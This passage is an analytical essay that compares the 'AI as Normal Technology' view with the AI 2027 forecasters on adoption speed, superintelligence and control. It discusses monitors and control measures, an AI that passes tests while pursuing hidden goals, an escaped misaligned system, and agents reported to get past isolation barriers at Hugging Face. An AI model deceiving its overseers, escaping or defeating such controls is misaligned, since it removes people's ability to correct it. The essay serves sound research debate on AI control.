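If AI spreads slowly, people have more chances to correct it. Hospitals learned that the sepsis tool worked badly while doctors were still making the decisions. Lawmakers can write rules after the first accidents, and workers can change jobs over a career rather than in a year. Slow spread therefore supports the view that people can correct AI in stages, at least for faults that show up in ordinary use.

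The speed at which AI spreads does not determine who is in control at the end. Tractors took forty years to replace horses, but the horses ended up no better off than if it had taken four. Unlike horses, people can use the time to protect themselves, but they may not do so if each step makes life a little easier. Kulveit and colleagues' account of displacement applies equally well whether the process takes five years or fifty.

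Slow adoption also doesn't give people more time to prepare for every danger. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that their argument about jobs doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A misaligned system that escaped from the company developing it wouldn't have to wait for banks and hospitals to adopt it either, though it might still need factories, money or human help.

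The value of extra time also depends on knowing how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare planning for what follows their scenario to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, takes this to mean that preparations made now for superintelligence would address the wrong problems. The AI 2027 team answers that people often regret starting too late, as with antibiotic resistance. Some early work could be useful whatever form the danger takes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

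### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are hardly different biologically from people who lived before technology, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. If power is the measure, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with their ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those people.

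Narayanan and Kapoor admit that chess is an exception. In the mixed chess teams that Vinge proposed, the human can now do little better than accept the computer's moves. They think few important tasks are like this, because few depend on very fast calculation. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits everyone, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise one test of persuasion because the people persuaded only had to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly.

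The AI 2027 team replied by citing a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues (2017), *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*. Size, like intelligence, is hard to define, and a long thin snake might be larger or smaller than a person depending on the measure, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The team also doubts that human performance is near any natural limit, because the best person in every field tends to be surpassed in later generations. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this misses their point, since they never said human ability was fixed and they expect AI to keep improving it.

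The parody shows that a concept can be useful even if its boundaries are vague, so the charge of incoherence fails. It does not refute the claim about people with AI, but that claim holds only as long as the person contributes something, such as knowledge, judgement or a useful check. A person who only approves what the AI proposes adds no capability, though the arrangement may still be safer than AI alone if the person can refuse. But if refusing usually makes the result worse, competitors who never refuse will have an advantage.

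### Control by ordinary means

More capable AI could lead to more powerful AI, and more powerful AI could lead to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop more capable AI from becoming more powerful, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power. They don't think this is especially hard or requires a scientific breakthrough.

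Narayanan and Kapoor take many of their methods for controlling AI from ordinary engineering. Auditors can examine a system before and after a company starts using it, and monitors can stop it when it behaves unusually. A system should have access only to what it needs for its task, and its actions should be reversible where possible. Simpler, more reliable AI systems can oversee stronger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the extreme measure of having a person approve every decision to fail, because the person will start approving decisions without checking them or the company will lose business to a less careful one.

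They also expect markets to help by rewarding caution. Of the self-driving car companies they compare, Waymo was the most cautious and has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving division. But they admit that markets did not reward caution in social media, because it is hard to prove that a particular feed harmed a particular person. They leave military AI out of their analysis, though it is where governments might be most tempted to give AI power quickly.

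Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scenario in which a machine destroys the world to make paperclips. They argue that nobody would give such a system important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. This argument works against a machine that obviously misunderstands instructions, but it is weaker against one that understands them well enough to pass every test while pursuing something else. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and say that defenders have advantages because they can examine the system's internals and use AI to detect deceptive behaviour.

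The AI 2027 team agrees that these controls are valuable for early systems, but compares relying on them for a superintelligence to relying on ordinary computer security against a foreign intelligence service. A spy agency has good passwords, but it also has to worry about whether its own employees are working for the enemy. The comparison assumes an opponent far more capable than the defenders, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there would be one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, yet they got past barriers meant to isolate them. This shows that ordinary controls can fail, though perhaps only because OpenAI had applied them badly.

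### Not coming, or not different

In November 2025 authors from both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. All the signatories agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology before strong AGI, but that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all".

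Narayanan and Kapoor usually reassure readers about work by saying that people will move to new tasks as machines take over old ones. They accepted that this would not hold for strong AGI, which would by definition also be better than people at moving to new tasks. Their thesis therefore depends on strong AGI not appearing soon, and they don't claim that electricity would be a good guide if it did. They think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. Three of the people who wrote AI 2027, by contrast, gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

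Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework may stay useful for much of a slower route, but they don't claim to see where that route ends. They say superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. None of this shows that a superintelligence would leave people in charge if it did exist. The claim that extinction is the default outcome applies only if someone builds one, so doubts about whether anyone can don't weaken it. Only their argument about control addresses that claim.

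Narayanan has since stated the condition more openly. In *What will be left for us to work on?* he said that AI improving itself should be taken seriously, though he did not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a research organisation that will study both the prospects for self-improvement and the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects.

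Tasks on which the two camps expect different results would give better evidence of whether strong AGI is coming soon than test scores or unemployment figures. Both camps expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, possibly by 2027 or 2028, and both expect most people to keep their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would look doubtful if agents began producing open-ended research that the original researchers accepted, and AI progress sped up without a matching rise in staff and chips. The AI 2027 forecast would look doubtful if AI companies automated one research task after another but each time ran into a new bottleneck outside the computer. Both camps also said they would not be very surprised if AI in 2029 still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris, so steady success at such chores well before then would be informative.

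It is harder to test whether a superintelligence would be different without having one, but researchers can study smaller gaps in ability. They could have a team of people and a weaker AI system supervise a stronger system instructed to hide something, then repeat the experiment with a wider gap. If the supervisors kept catching it, the result would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control. If they caught it less often as the gap grew, ordinary controls would be a poor plan for a system far beyond human ability, however slowly companies adopted it.
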